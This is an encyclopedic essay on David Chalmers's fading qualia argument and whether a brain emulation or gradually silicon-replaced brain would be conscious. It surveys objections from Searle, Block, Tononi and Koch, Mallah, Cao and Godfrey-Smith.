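# Fading qualia and gradual neuron replacement: would an uploaded mind be a zombie?

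## Uploads, zombies and the question the argument answers

The fading qualia argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Its conclusion is that any system organized in the same way as a conscious brain would also be conscious, whether it was made of cells, silicon or something else. David Chalmers gave the best-known version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). The argument matters for mind uploading because an uploaded mind is supposed to have the organization of a brain without the brain itself.

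Uploading a person means emulating their whole brain on a computer in the hope that the person carries on there. In rough outline, whole brain emulation would begin with a scan that records every neuron in a brain and every connection between neurons. Programmers would turn the record into a model in which each simulated neuron responds to incoming signals as the real one would. A computer would then run the model and exchange signals with a real or simulated body.

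Nobody is close to uploading a human brain, which has some 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons driving a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walks and grooms but cannot form a memory, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) looked into a later burst of fly-brain demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

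Suppose engineers succeed in emulating a person on a computer, and the emulation talks, jokes and sulks just as the person did. The philosophical question is whether it feels anything.

### What the copy might lack

*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts. Ned Block, a New York University philosopher who has long doubted that the right computations are enough for experience, said on the podcast Mindscape in January 2026 that no one can define this felt quality: "You really kind of have to point to it." In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) give as examples the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate.

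Block contrasts experience in this sense with what he calls access consciousness, the availability of information throughout a mind for reasoning, deciding and reporting. A perfect emulation would have access consciousness by construction. If it were shown a red jersey, information about the jersey would reach its simulated planning, memory and speech. That leaves open whether red would look like anything to it, and Block thinks machines with access consciousness but no feeling are a real possibility.

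A *zombie upload* is a digital emulation that behaves like the original person but has no conscious experience. It complains of a headache, asks for an aspirin and describes the throbbing, but feels no pain.

Philosophers usually use "zombie" to mean a being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, applies the word to a simulated brain and notes that this use differs from the usual one. A zombie upload runs on chips, so it differs physically from the person in many ways, any of which might matter to consciousness.

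If there could be a physically identical zombie, then experience looks like something over and above the physical, which is roughly what dualists think. Believing in zombie uploads doesn't require dualism. Someone who thinks experience is an entirely physical process, like digestion, can consistently hold that computers don't undergo it. Block is a physicalist and takes zombie uploads seriously, while Chalmers, whom Block describes as basically a dualist, argues that they could not occur.

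### The same organization in two materials

Chalmers's argument relies on *functional organization*, the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. He specifies a functional organization by listing the components, the possible states of each component, and the dependency relations. These relations determine how each component's state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components. The specification does not include what the components are made of.

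A toy system makes this easier to see. It has the same three kinds of logic gate (OR, AND and XOR) as an example by the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*. The parts are A, B and C, and each is either on or off. At every tick of a clock, three rules apply:

- A comes on if B or C, or both, were on.
- B comes on only if A and C were both on.
- C comes on if exactly one of A and B was on.

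For an input, add a button that switches B on. For an output, add a lamp that shines whenever C is on. With everything off, everything stays off. Press the button once and this happens:

| Tick | A | B | C | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | on | off | dark |
| 1 | on | off | on | lit |
| 2 | on | on | on | lit |
| 3 | on | on | off | dark |
| 4 | on | off | off | dark |
| 5 | off | off | on | lit |
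| 6 | on | off | off | dark |

From tick 4 onwards the system alternates between two states, and the lamp blinks for ever.

This system could be built in two ways. In one version, the parts are transistor circuits, and "on" means a high voltage. In the other, they are water tanks, and "on" means full; floats in each tank work the valves that fill and drain the other two. The water version is slower, but it has the same functional organization because it also has three parts with two states each, connected by the same rules. When the two systems are also in the same state, they are *functional isomorphs*. Chalmers adds the condition about states because otherwise his sleeping twin, who certainly doesn't share his experiences, would count as sharing his organization.

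The dependency relations cover what would happen if the parts were in different states, as well as what does happen. Matching the lamp's pattern is therefore not enough, since a clockwork timer could do that with no A, B or C inside it. Even a recording that replayed the states of all three parts would lack the relations. Holding B off at tick 2 in the real system would keep the lamp lit at tick 3, when it would otherwise have gone dark, but in the recording the lamp would go dark anyway.

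A brain has functional organization at many levels. At a very coarse level, it is a two-part system in which one hemisphere acts on the other. Chalmers wants a level fine enough to determine all of a person's behavioural dispositions, meaning everything the person would say or do in any situation, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient. An isomorph of a person at that level behaves, by definition, as the person would.

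To address what an upload would feel, Chalmers proposes a principle of *organizational invariance*, according to which any system with the same functional organization as a conscious one has exactly the same kind of experience. The principle rules out absent qualia, where the second system feels nothing, and inverted qualia, where, say, red things look to it the way blue things look to the original. There are no zombie uploads if the principle is true and an emulation really does share the brain's functional organization, but critics dispute both conditions.

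### Possible in which sense?

Ask a philosopher whether a zombie upload is possible and the reply will probably be another question. A situation is *logically* possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is *metaphysically* possible if the world really could have been that way. These can come apart: "water without hydrogen" contains no obvious contradiction, yet many philosophers hold that, given what water is, there could never have been any. And a situation is *nomologically* possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. A pig that outruns light is a coherent idea, but the laws of physics forbid it. (None of this concerns what engineers can manage. A gold ball a mile wide breaks no law of nature, though nobody is going to make one.)

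Chalmers grants that absent qualia are at least intelligible, and that their logical or metaphysical possibility would be enough to refute some strong forms of functionalism, such as the view that phenomenal properties just are functional properties. But his own claim concerns the third kind of possibility, and intelligibility is little evidence of that. He points out that we can make sense of a world without relativity, but this doesn't falsify Einstein's theory.

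The laws that connect physical systems with experience raise two questions. The first is whether the laws are necessary or could have been otherwise, as perhaps the law of gravity could. The second is which physical properties a system needs in order to have experience. Whether an upload has experiences depends on the second question, not on how easily we can imagine either outcome. It has them if organization is what the laws require, and has none if they require some chemical or physical feature that computers lack.

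### Who thinks an upload could be a zombie

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) holds that mental states are biological products of the brain's causal powers, and that no system acquires those powers just by running a program. Block has argued that a system could share the brain's organization but be built so strangely that it seems to lack experience. He now suggests that experience may require the brain's kind of mechanism as well as its computations. Tononi and Koch hold that experience depends on a system's physical causal structure, and that a digital computer does not acquire the brain's causal structure by simulating the brain.

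The first two positions are less sweeping than people often suppose. Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding and mentions pain only as a passing comparison. He also allows that Martians might have minds with brains made of different stuff, and calls this an empirical question. Block says he is not a "substrate dependence person". He accepts that neurons using other ions, or even some silicon counterpart, might be enough for consciousness if the mechanisms were similar enough. He calls his biological view "equally plausible" with its computational rival and says he has no really strong evidence for his own.

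There is also a biological view on which uploads would not be zombies. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, separates two positions that are often held together. The first is that computers of any foreseeable design cannot match even the broad functions and behaviour of a conscious animal. In that case, an upload would visibly fail to act like the person. The second is that computers could match all of that and still have the wrong substrate for consciousness. Only the second position allows for an upload that passes for the person and feels nothing.

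Tononi and Koch, the bluntest of the three parties, defend integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that an experience is identical to a certain kind of physical cause-effect structure. In their 2015 paper, they consider the hardest case for their side, a computer that simulates the biophysics of the neurons and synapses in the relevant parts of a human brain. They accept that this machine would replicate every relevant functional role, but still conclude that "a simulation of our conscious brain will not have consciousness", just as a simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. Shanahan explains that, on this view, an upload that copied a brain neuron by neuron and synapse by synapse would experience nothing, even if nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's.

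Elsewhere in the paper Tononi and Koch write "next to nothing" rather than "nothing" because they treat the simulation and the computer running it separately. They flatly deny that the simulation is conscious. The computer is a real physical object, and they only "suspect" that it would break up into many tiny systems, each with a trace of consciousness at most. This would be no comfort to the person who paid for the upload, since none of those traces would amount to a person's headache, let alone a person's life.

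### The stand-off

Before the replacement argument, critics usually attacked functionalism by describing a system that had the right organization but seemed obviously unconscious. In Block's most famous case, the government of China persuades its billion citizens to carry out the functions of a human mind for an hour. Each citizen plays the role of one small part, signalling to others by radio, and together they operate an artificial body. Many people feel sure that the nation as a whole doesn't have experiences such as headaches. If they are right, having the right organization is not enough for consciousness.

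Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese turning valves on an elaborate set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Questions go in, the man follows instructions about which valves to turn, and answers in Chinese come out. The man doesn't understand the questions or the answers, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand them.

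Chalmers replies that it is equally counterintuitive that a hundred billion suitably organized neurons should give rise to consciousness, "and yet it happens". If intuition is wrong about brains, the one case we can check from our own experience, we have little reason to trust it about whether nations or pipes could be conscious.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that the crowd is too small. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that they calculated an adequate version would need at least 10^30,000,000 participants, a number so far beyond comprehension that our feelings about a billion people tell us little. This reply works well for the functionalism that Block was attacking, which described minds as Turing machines, but less well for Chalmers's kind. The Churchlands' number is about how many joint states a hundred million on-off parts can take, whereas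 a neuron-level organization needs only one participant per neuron. Tononi and Koch put the human brain at 86 billion neurons, so roughly ten times the Earth's population would be enough. That scenario is far-fetched but hardly incomprehensible, and the intuition that such a crowd would not be conscious survives.

Searle has another argument, which doesn't need a strange realization. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, so why should a simulation of a mind have a mind? Block prefers to talk about carrying out computations. A machine can carry out the computations that correspond to freezing without freezing anything, but a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning arguably does reason. Block doesn't claim to know whether experience is like freezing or like reasoning: "I think we just don't know". The rainstorm analogy therefore leaves open whether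 a simulated mind would have experiences.

Running the upload and asking whether it is conscious can't settle the matter either, because both sides predict that it will insist it is, just as the person would. Inspecting the hardware doesn't help, since both sides already know that it is made of chips. Chalmers concludes that the debate over absent qualia tends towards a stand-off, with intuitions on each side and few grounds for choosing between them.

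In the replacement argument, Chalmers starts with an ordinary person, whose consciousness nobody disputes, and asks what would happen to that person's experience if chips replaced their neurons a few at a time. He does not present the argument as a proof, and he doubts that proof is possible on this subject. He writes that an opponent can still believe in absent qualia, but "the cost is higher than one might have expected".

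## The fading qualia argument, premise by premise

The replacement story is older than Chalmers's argument and was first used for other purposes. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used it to argue against Searle in a commentary printed with Searle's paper. He imagined chips gradually replacing your brain cells, each chip with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. If Searle were right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now, except that you would eventually "stop meaning anything by it". His argument was about meaning rather than experience. Savitt discussed similar replacements in 1982, as did Cuda in *Against neural chauvinism* in 1985.

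Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, described an operation he hoped would one day be offered. A robot surgeon opens the skull of an awake patient, models a clump of about 100 neurons, and runs the model on a computer beside the table. The patient presses a button to switch between the clump and the model until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and moves on to the next. Moravec assumes that the patient's mind ends up in the computer. The button test could not confirm this, because if the model does the clump's job, the patient will report no difference whether or not their experience has changed.

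In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle called the scenario "something of an old chestnut" and said he didn't know who had used it first. Chalmers added a close look at people partway through the replacement, whose brains are part neuron and part chip.

### From Dave to Robot

Chalmers begins by granting his opponent's view for the sake of argument. He supposes that an ordinary person has a functional isomorph, called Robot, with silicon chips for neurons and, for that reason, no experience at all. In the 1995 paper, the ordinary person is Chalmers himself, but *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) more conveniently calls him Dave.

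Surgeons start by replacing one of Dave's neurons with a chip. Transducers on the chip convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal and sends the result out in electrical and chemical form, so the surrounding neurons receive just what the original neuron would have sent them.

Next the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron. Two adjacent chips can exchange signals without ions, so the surgeons replace the converters between them with a standard digital connection. As the patch of silicon grows, it uses biochemistry only at its edge. In the last case there are no neurons left, and transducers link the chips to the eyes, ears and muscles. If other brain cells, such as glia, turn out to matter, the surgeons replace them too.

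Every system in the series has Dave's functional organization, and therefore his behaviour. Chalmers imagines them all at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans and the smell of junk food. The players wear bright red and yellow, and Dave has a throbbing headache. Robot cheers at the same moments and complains of the same headache, but by hypothesis feels nothing. Joe is about halfway along the series, and his experience has degraded but not disappeared. Chalmers asks what the game is like for him.

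### The premises

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, gets the argument down to two premises. If absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia are possible; fading qualia are not possible; so absent qualia are not possible either. "Possible" here means possible under the actual laws of nature. A longer version shows where the argument could go wrong:

1. If Robot has no experience, then somewhere between Dave and Robot experience either vanishes at a single step or fades over many steps.
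2. Vanishing at a single step would need a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature, unlike any we know of.
3. Fading would mean that Joe, who is rational and conscious, is wrong about nearly everything he feels.
4. It is very implausible that a rational, conscious person could be so wrong.
5. So Robot very probably has experience.

The opening premise is mostly logic. Shanahan lists three possible outcomes of gradual replacement: consciousness disappears at some threshold, fades away, or persists throughout. If Robot feels nothing, consciousness cannot persist throughout. The premise also rests on the empirical assumption that the laws of nature allow the intermediate cases to exist.

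The premise about discontinuity combines an empirical claim about the laws physicists have found so far with a bet that the laws governing experience resemble them. The premise that Joe is wrong follows from how Chalmers describes him, if a certain view of belief is correct. The premise that Joe's error is implausible is a judgement, though Chalmers supports it with an observed regularity. Because the argument relies on such judgements, it can show only that Robot is probably conscious.

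Some versions of the argument assume that a single chip makes no difference to experience. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction: one replacement is negligible and so leaves consciousness as it was, the same goes for the next, and therefore the all-silicon brain is conscious. Chalmers's premises don't include this assumption. He allows that experience might fade a little with each chip, and objects to the kind of person this would produce halfway through. This is also his reply to the charge that he is making a slippery slope argument.

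### Vanishing at a single step

Suppose one system in the series has the full experience of the game, and the next, with one more chip, has none. The surgeons could then switch the whole experience on and off by swapping that one neuron in and out. Chalmers finds this implausible "if not entirely bizarre". He also thinks any threshold, such as 50 per cent neurons or 25 per cent, would be arbitrary. The surgeons could even replace the crucial neuron bit by bit, in which case changing a few molecules would end the whole experience.

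Small causes sometimes have huge effects, as in the weather, but Chalmers argues in a footnote that the effect in such systems still depends continuously on the cause. Between a small cause that produces a storm and a slightly different one that doesn't, there are causes that would produce something in between. If experience works the same way, it would still fade through intermediate states. Chalmers adds that this sensitivity arises from many gradual dependencies acting together, and he sees no way for them to produce a true jump, so sudden loss would require a jump in the fundamental laws.

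The blinking is the weakest part of this case. Mogensen notes that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in discrete frames with gaps between them. If that idea is right, experience may blink off and on all day without our noticing, because we experience nothing during the gaps.

Chalmers's objection to the discontinuity matters more, and it relies on extrapolation. Nobody has yet found a law that links a physical quantity to an amount of experience, so our evidence that such laws are continuous comes entirely from other parts of nature. A dualist, who already thinks experience is unlike the rest of nature, has less reason than most to trust that evidence. But an opponent who accepts that experience could vanish suddenly still has to explain why the jump happens where it does.

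### What Joe gets wrong

Joe sees a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a very mild twinge. Chalmers isn't committed to these details. Joe's experiences might instead darken almost to black, or decay in some way that we can't imagine. But Chalmers insists that the brightness and the fine distinctions between shades must disappear before the experience does. If all of Dave's distinctions survived until the final moment and then disappeared together, that would be another case of sudden loss.

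Joe nevertheless exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise, because he is disposed to say whatever Dave would say. If what a person judges depends on how their brain functions, Joe sincerely judges that the red is bright. Mogensen spells out that the argument also requires noticing to be a kind of cognitive processing fixed by the brain's fine-grained functional organization. Dave notices no mismatch between his experience and his reports because there is none. Joe's processing is the same as Dave's, so he notices no mismatch either, even though his is enormous.

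Robot also talks about a headache it doesn't have, but Chalmers puts no weight on this because "there is nobody in there to be wrong". Joe, however, is conscious. He is also sensible, attentive and free of any psychiatric disorder, unlike the patients who deny their own blindness. Chalmers says that in every case we know of, conscious beings with the right concepts can at least form reasonable judgements about their experience when they aren't distracted or irrational.

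This is a generalization from experience, and everyone observed so far has had a brain without chips. An opponent can say that the feeling and the judgement normally agree because neurons produce both, and that replacement would be the first procedure to separate them. Nothing we have observed so far rules this out. But it would mean that our accuracy about our own feelings depends on what we are made of, even when how we think stays the same. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that consciousness is "such an ill-behaved phenomenon".

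### Searle's trapped patient

Perhaps Joe would know that something was wrong but be unable to say so. Searle had imagined such a patient three years before Chalmers's paper. The patient is going blind because their brain is deteriorating, so doctors implant silicon chips in the visual cortex, and the patient's sight returns. As the deterioration continues, the doctors add more chips until chips have replaced the whole brain.

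Searle imagines several ways this might turn out. In one, the patient's mental life goes on as before, while in another, their experience gradually shrinks. In the second case, the doctors hold up something red and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that they are going totally blind, but hears their own voice, outside their control, reporting a red object. Eventually the patient has no experience left but still seems fine to observers. If fading were like this, the patient would be right about their own experience and only their speech would be wrong.

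Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support the patient's new beliefs. Dave doesn't have the thought "I'm going blind", the wish to cry out or the amazement. The surviving neurons can't be supporting these mental states, because they are a subset of Dave's neurons and work the same way, and in Dave they support ordinary thoughts about basketball. The chips only do what the missing neurons did, and Searle would hardly want to attribute beliefs to the chips. So the patient would have to stop enjoying the game and start thinking "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" without any change in how the brain functions.

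That reply is good if the patient is a functional isomorph of their former self, but Searle may not have been describing one. He says that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system, which is a much weaker condition than duplicating the function of each neuron. A system could meet that condition with a very different internal organization, in which activity in the surviving neurons produced panic while the chips controlled speech. Such a patient would not be a counterexample to organizational invariance, which covers only systems that share the original's organization. Chalmers makes the same point about another of Searle's outcomes, in which the chips slowly leave the patient paralysed.

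Searle wanted to show that consciousness and behaviour are separate, so he needed only cases that we can't rule out a priori. He wasn't predicting what would happen if silicon replaced neurons, and he thought it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all their causal powers.

### What the reply assumes about belief

The claim that there is no room for new beliefs assumes that a person's beliefs can't change unless their functioning changes. Chalmers says that only a dualist "of a very strong variety" would deny that beliefs must be reflected in a system's functioning. But a physicalist could deny this too, because replacing a neuron with a chip is a physical change, and beliefs might depend partly on material. Searle comes close to this view when he writes that functional role is irrelevant to whether conscious mental phenomena exist.

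Chalmers has a further argument that does apply to physicalists. The rule connecting brains to beliefs would have to be wildly arbitrary if the same organization amounted to thinking "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon. This seems right, at least for the trapped patient, because there is no obvious reason why silicon should give someone a true and detailed belief about their own predicament rather than a belief about something unrelated, such as cricket.

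But the chips might remove beliefs without replacing them. Mallah, a functionalist himself, suggests this on behalf of the anti-functionalist in *The partial brain thought experiment*. On this view, Joe's beliefs decay along with his experience while his behaviour stays the same. When he tells his neighbour that the uniforms are bright red, he isn't mistaken, because he no longer believes anything about them. He is much like Pylyshyn's speaker, whose words have stopped meaning anything.

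Mallah points out that Chalmers has defended his argument in a similar way. Mark Bishop had imagined gradually replacing a system's parts with dummies that run through a fixed sequence of states whatever the other parts do. Bishop claimed that, by the reasoning of the fading qualia argument, experience should survive that too. Chalmers answered that this process would plausibly destroy the system's beliefs gradually, and that his argument doesn't apply when beliefs are not preserved. Mallah thinks a committed anti-functionalist can say the same about replacing neurons with chips.

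Unlike chips, though, dummies change the functional organization, because they destroy the dependency relations between the parts. To use Mallah's reply, the opponent has to hold that believing, like feeling, requires neurons. Searle might well accept this, but it is less attractive to someone like Block, who thinks a machine could reason and report without feeling anything.

The order of replacement is also a problem for the reply. The surgeons could replace the visual areas first and the neurons Joe's beliefs depend on last. Mallah raises cases like this against Chalmers's answer to Bishop, and they are an equal problem here. Joe's beliefs would still depend on healthy neurons while his visual experience faded, so he would be wrong about it after all. The opponent could insist that beliefs about colour need the visual neurons too, but they would then be defending a theory of belief that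 few people would have adopted for its own sake.

Mallah's main thought experiment more directly challenges the claim that such error is implausible. Suppose surgeons remove parts of a brain without replacing them, but supply the cut edges with exactly the signals they would have received, so the rest works as before. Mallah argues that experience must then shrink as the brain does. While an intact brain thinks "23 plus 45 equals 68", a partial brain that has lost the units column thinks something like "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_", and nothing seems missing to it. A partial brain that has lost its visual system but kept the areas responsible for beliefs will still believe that it sees.

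This partial brain would be a conscious system that is badly wrong about its own experience, and functionalists would have to accept that possibility as readily as anyone. Chalmers can reply that his generalization covers only unimpaired systems, and that a partial brain is missing much of the cognitive machinery that Joe still has. His premise therefore allows for subjects who lose experience without noticing, provided their means of noticing are impaired.

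### Dozing off, dogs and trilobites

Experience fades every night as people fall asleep, and it presumably gets dimmer as one goes back along the evolutionary chain from humans to trilobites. Chalmers accepts both as examples of experience coming in degrees. They don't contradict his claim that experience doesn't fade while functioning stays the same.

In the familiar cases, functioning changes too. A drowsy person responds sluggishly and doesn't usually believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog has poorer colour experience than we do, and it also tells fewer colours apart. But Joe can still distinguish wavelengths of light as finely as Dave can, and he judges that he sees the differences.

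These cases give Chalmers only limited support. We rely on what people say, do or remember to tell that their experience has faded. If experience ever faded with no change in functioning, it would leave no such trace, so it isn't surprising that every known case of fading comes with a functional change. The sleeper and the dog show that ordinary fading is compatible with organizational invariance, which is all Chalmers needs from them, but they are poor evidence that experience never fades without a functional change.

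### From chips to marks on paper

The argument doesn't depend on silicon. Chalmers points out that the surgeons could instead replace the neurons one by one with homunculi, tiny people who each do the work of a single cell. The people could also be of normal size and work outside the head by radio, which is essentially Block's population of China. One person could then take over another's job, keeping a written record of the state of each component, and this could continue until a single person does everything. By the same reasoning, that system also has experiences, but they don't belong to the person doing the work, whom Chalmers calls "a sort of causal facilitator".

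The three-part system from the previous section shows how paper could have the same organization as circuits. A clerk could keep three slips marked A, B and C, each reading "on" or "off", and rewrite them at every tick according to the rules. If someone alters slip B, the later states of A and C change just as they would in the transistor version. The slips' states depend on one another through the clerk.

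At one update per second, the clerk would need about 2,700 years to update all 86 billion neurons in a brain once. No real neuron can go that long without its next input, so a Joe who was half neurons and half paperwork could hardly exist. The series could instead go from neurons to silicon chips and then from chips to paper, since chips can run as slowly as one likes. Chalmers also thinks it would be arbitrary to accept the principle only for systems that have a gradual route between them.

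This single-clerk system closely resembles Searle's Chinese room, where the man from the water-pipe case follows written rules instead of turning valves. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle repeated that running a program is not enough by itself for consciousness, but denied having shown that a computer can't be conscious. Chalmers can agree that the person in the room understands nothing, because on his view the person is not the one having the experiences.

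The extension makes the conclusion harder to believe. It doesn't strengthen the argument, because it uses the same premises and adds no evidence for them. Anyone who is certain that marks on paper can't have a headache can infer that one of the premises is false, most likely the one about Joe's error.

Whether that is reasonable depends on which conviction deserves more trust. The premise about Joe has some support, since people are usually right about their vivid, immediate experiences. The conviction about paper has no comparable support, because nobody has ever encountered a stack of paper organized like a brain. Chalmers seems to have the stronger position, but not by enough to make a conscious paper system easy to accept. An opponent can rationally grant that Joe's error would be strange and still find a suffering filing cabinet stranger.

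### A law rather than an identity

By itself, the fading qualia argument concludes that functional isomorphs of conscious systems are conscious. It leaves open whether their experiences are the same. If Robot saw blue where Dave sees red, the systems in between might see something intermediate, and none of them need be wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was. Chalmers uses a second argument, about dancing qualia, to exclude that possibility and reach the full principle of organizational invariance. In 1995 he thought the second argument more convincing, even as a case against absent qualia. Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument stronger.

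Even the full principle is only that, under the actual laws of nature, the right organization guarantees the experience, just as having mass guarantees exerting a gravitational pull. The experience need not be identical or reducible to the functional organization that determines it, so Chalmers calls this position *nonreductive functionalism*. It is compatible with some forms of physicalism and also with property dualism, the view that experience is a further, non-physical property of physical things. Aides explains in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that Chalmers, who believes consciousness is irreducible, designed the thought experiments to show that this irreducibility is no barrier to building a conscious computer.

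Chalmers gives two reasons why the argument can't establish anything stronger. First, a mistaken Joe is implausible but intelligible, so the argument doesn't show that he is logically impossible. Second, even if he were, the argument starts from the fact that brains like Dave's produce experience, which we know only because we have brains and experiences. At most, it would then be a necessary truth that if one system with a given organization is conscious, so is every other system with that organization. We would still have to find out whether any such system is conscious.

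The principle also doesn't specify which organizations produce experience or what a given one feels like, and Chalmers doesn't regard it as a fundamental law. It doesn't settle whether a machine that merely behaves like Dave, but works quite differently inside, is conscious. Mogensen stresses that it implies only a conditional about silicon: if the laws of nature allow a silicon isomorph of a conscious brain, that isomorph is conscious. If no chip can do everything a neuron does, the principle could still be true, but there would be no silicon brain for it to apply to.

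## Whether a chip could do everything a neuron does

The surgeons in Chalmers's story can replace neurons with chips only if a chip can do a neuron's job. Real neurons do much more than add up their inputs and then either fire or not, which makes them harder to copy. Several philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that silicon could do everything a neuron does.

### What a neuron does besides firing

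Under Chalmers's definition of functional organization, the chip must copy everything a neuron does that affects the later states of other parts of the system or the person's behaviour, and can leave out the rest.

Releasing and taking up chemicals passes the test easily. Much of this, but not all, happens at synapses, the narrow junctions between neurons. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) quotes Block's point that some transmitter seeps slowly into the fluid around the cells, and that many types of molecule pass directly between neurons through gap junctions. Nitric oxide also drifts through the brain. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (Godfrey-Smith 2016) says that it affects how synapses change, and that neurons, glial cells and blood vessels all exchange it. Inside the silicon patch, where wires have replaced the chemistry, the chips would have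 to calculate where all these molecules would have gone.

A neuron also changes as it works, and it responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) counts these internal changes among a neuron's outputs because they alter how it will respond later. She partly accepts the objection that this plasticity hardly matters to perception or action at an instant, but only for stretches of a few hundred milliseconds. An upload that lived any longer would need to learn.

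Hormones in the blood change how readily neurons respond, which affects mood, hunger and alertness. A chip could detect hormones with a chemical sensor, or through a wire from a sensor elsewhere, so this is probably one of the easier functions to reproduce.

The surgeons would have to copy only some of what glia, the brain's other cells, do. Neurons can't survive without glia, but a chip doesn't need to be kept alive. The surgeons would still have to copy the functions of astrocytes, star-shaped glia that regulate synapses. Cao cites evidence that astrocytes also directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including the startle response. Chalmers allows the surgeons to replace glia.

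ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also carries signals between neurons and from astrocytes. The surgeons therefore can't neatly divide the brain's chemistry into fuel, which a battery could replace, and messages. Thagard makes a related case in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), arguing that unavoidable tradeoffs between energy and information count against the idea that the material doesn't matter.

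Finally, a neuron's activity alters the electric field around it, which can influence whether neighbouring neurons fire. Campero and colleagues describe work from Earl Miller's laboratory, which found that the neurons maintaining a single memory vary from trial to trial. Miller argues that the electric field stays stable. If the neighbours' firing depends on the field, the chips must reproduce that effect, which they could in principle compute. Johnjoe McFadden thinks the field binds an experience into a whole, and predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious. On his view, computing the field's effects would not be enough, because the chips would still lack the right field. His view therefore conflicts with organizational invariance, whereas the other items on this list only make an isomorph harder to build.

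### Few materials for the job

None of these activities is obviously impossible to copy on its own, but Cao's argument is about copying them all at once. Defenders of *multiple realizability*, the claim that physically very different systems can have the same mental states, usually illustrate it with simple, single-purpose functions, such as holding a door open, which almost any heavy object can do. A neuron does many jobs with the same molecules, and each additional job rules out more materials.

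Campero and colleagues summarize what Cao thinks a replacement neuron would need. It would have to respond to a variety of biochemical influences, and its sensitivity to them would have to vary from place to place and with the cell's history. It would also have to modify itself constantly, changing both how it fires and how it releases transmitter. Cao concludes that nobody could carry out Chalmers's replacement, and she thinks both the laws of nature and engineering limits prevent it.

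Silicon could be unable to do everything a neuron does even if carbon has no special capacity for feeling. Cao points out that the brain's greyish-pink colour isn't one of its functional properties, yet there is plausibly no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does. If so, a green functional duplicate is impossible, even though colour is irrelevant to the mind.

A digital chip can calculate what a molecule would do without containing the molecule, but Cao replies that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation. She thinks the computing demands could grow until the laws of nature ruled out some simulations in the time and space available. Putting the computer outside the skull and linking it by radio would help with space but not with time, because the computer would still have to keep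 up with the remaining neurons.

But the demands are this high only if the chip has to follow individual molecules. A model of a synapse might leave out most of the chemistry and still release the right amount of transmitter at the right moment. How much a model can safely omit is an empirical question. Cao's evidence makes an exact silicon neuron look unlikely but doesn't show that it is impossible. Campero and colleagues put her argument in their middle category, for objections that make digital consciousness improbable rather than strictly impossible. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific capacities under restricted conditions, but she doubts that the whole collection of processes that makes up a mind can be copied.

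Engineers have copied some of a neuron's electrical behaviour. In 1991 Mahowald and Douglas presented an analogue circuit with some of a neuron's functional characteristics. In 2019 another team recreated ion channels, the passageways that control firing, on silicon chips. According to The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits*, these chips mimicked neurons from a rat's hippocampus and respiratory system using a billionth of the power that earlier designs needed. The researchers were using the device to adjust breathing and heart-pacing rhythms in live rats and sheep, and were still developing silicon synapses to connect several chips. Matching a cell's firing tests only one item on the list above, and is no evidence that a chip can also handle drifting nitric oxide or signals from astrocytes.

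### Metabolism and being alive

Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how cells stay alive. Metabolism takes place in water at the scale of nanometres, where molecules behave nothing like the parts of a familiar machine. Water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and a cell works by biasing the resulting random movements in useful directions. He argues that a neuron's information processing is part of this activity, so a device without a metabolism can share only the coarser features of what a neuron does.

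Godfrey-Smith applies this to the fading qualia case. He argues that as chips replaced the neurons, the patient's insides would work "more and more differently", and the patient's behaviour would gradually change too. He thinks the internal changes might remove the experience, and that the changes in behaviour would only be symptoms of them.

In 2016 he argued only that there is no reason to think the usual kinds of AI system could have experience relevantly like ours, which is a weaker claim than that only living things can feel. He allows that someone might build an artificial system with the right functional profile, but that profile would have to include living activity. Rosenberg rejects the whole approach in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* (2018), largely because of the nature of metabolism and its modularity. If metabolism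 is modular, surgeons might be able to replace some of it and leave the rest alone.

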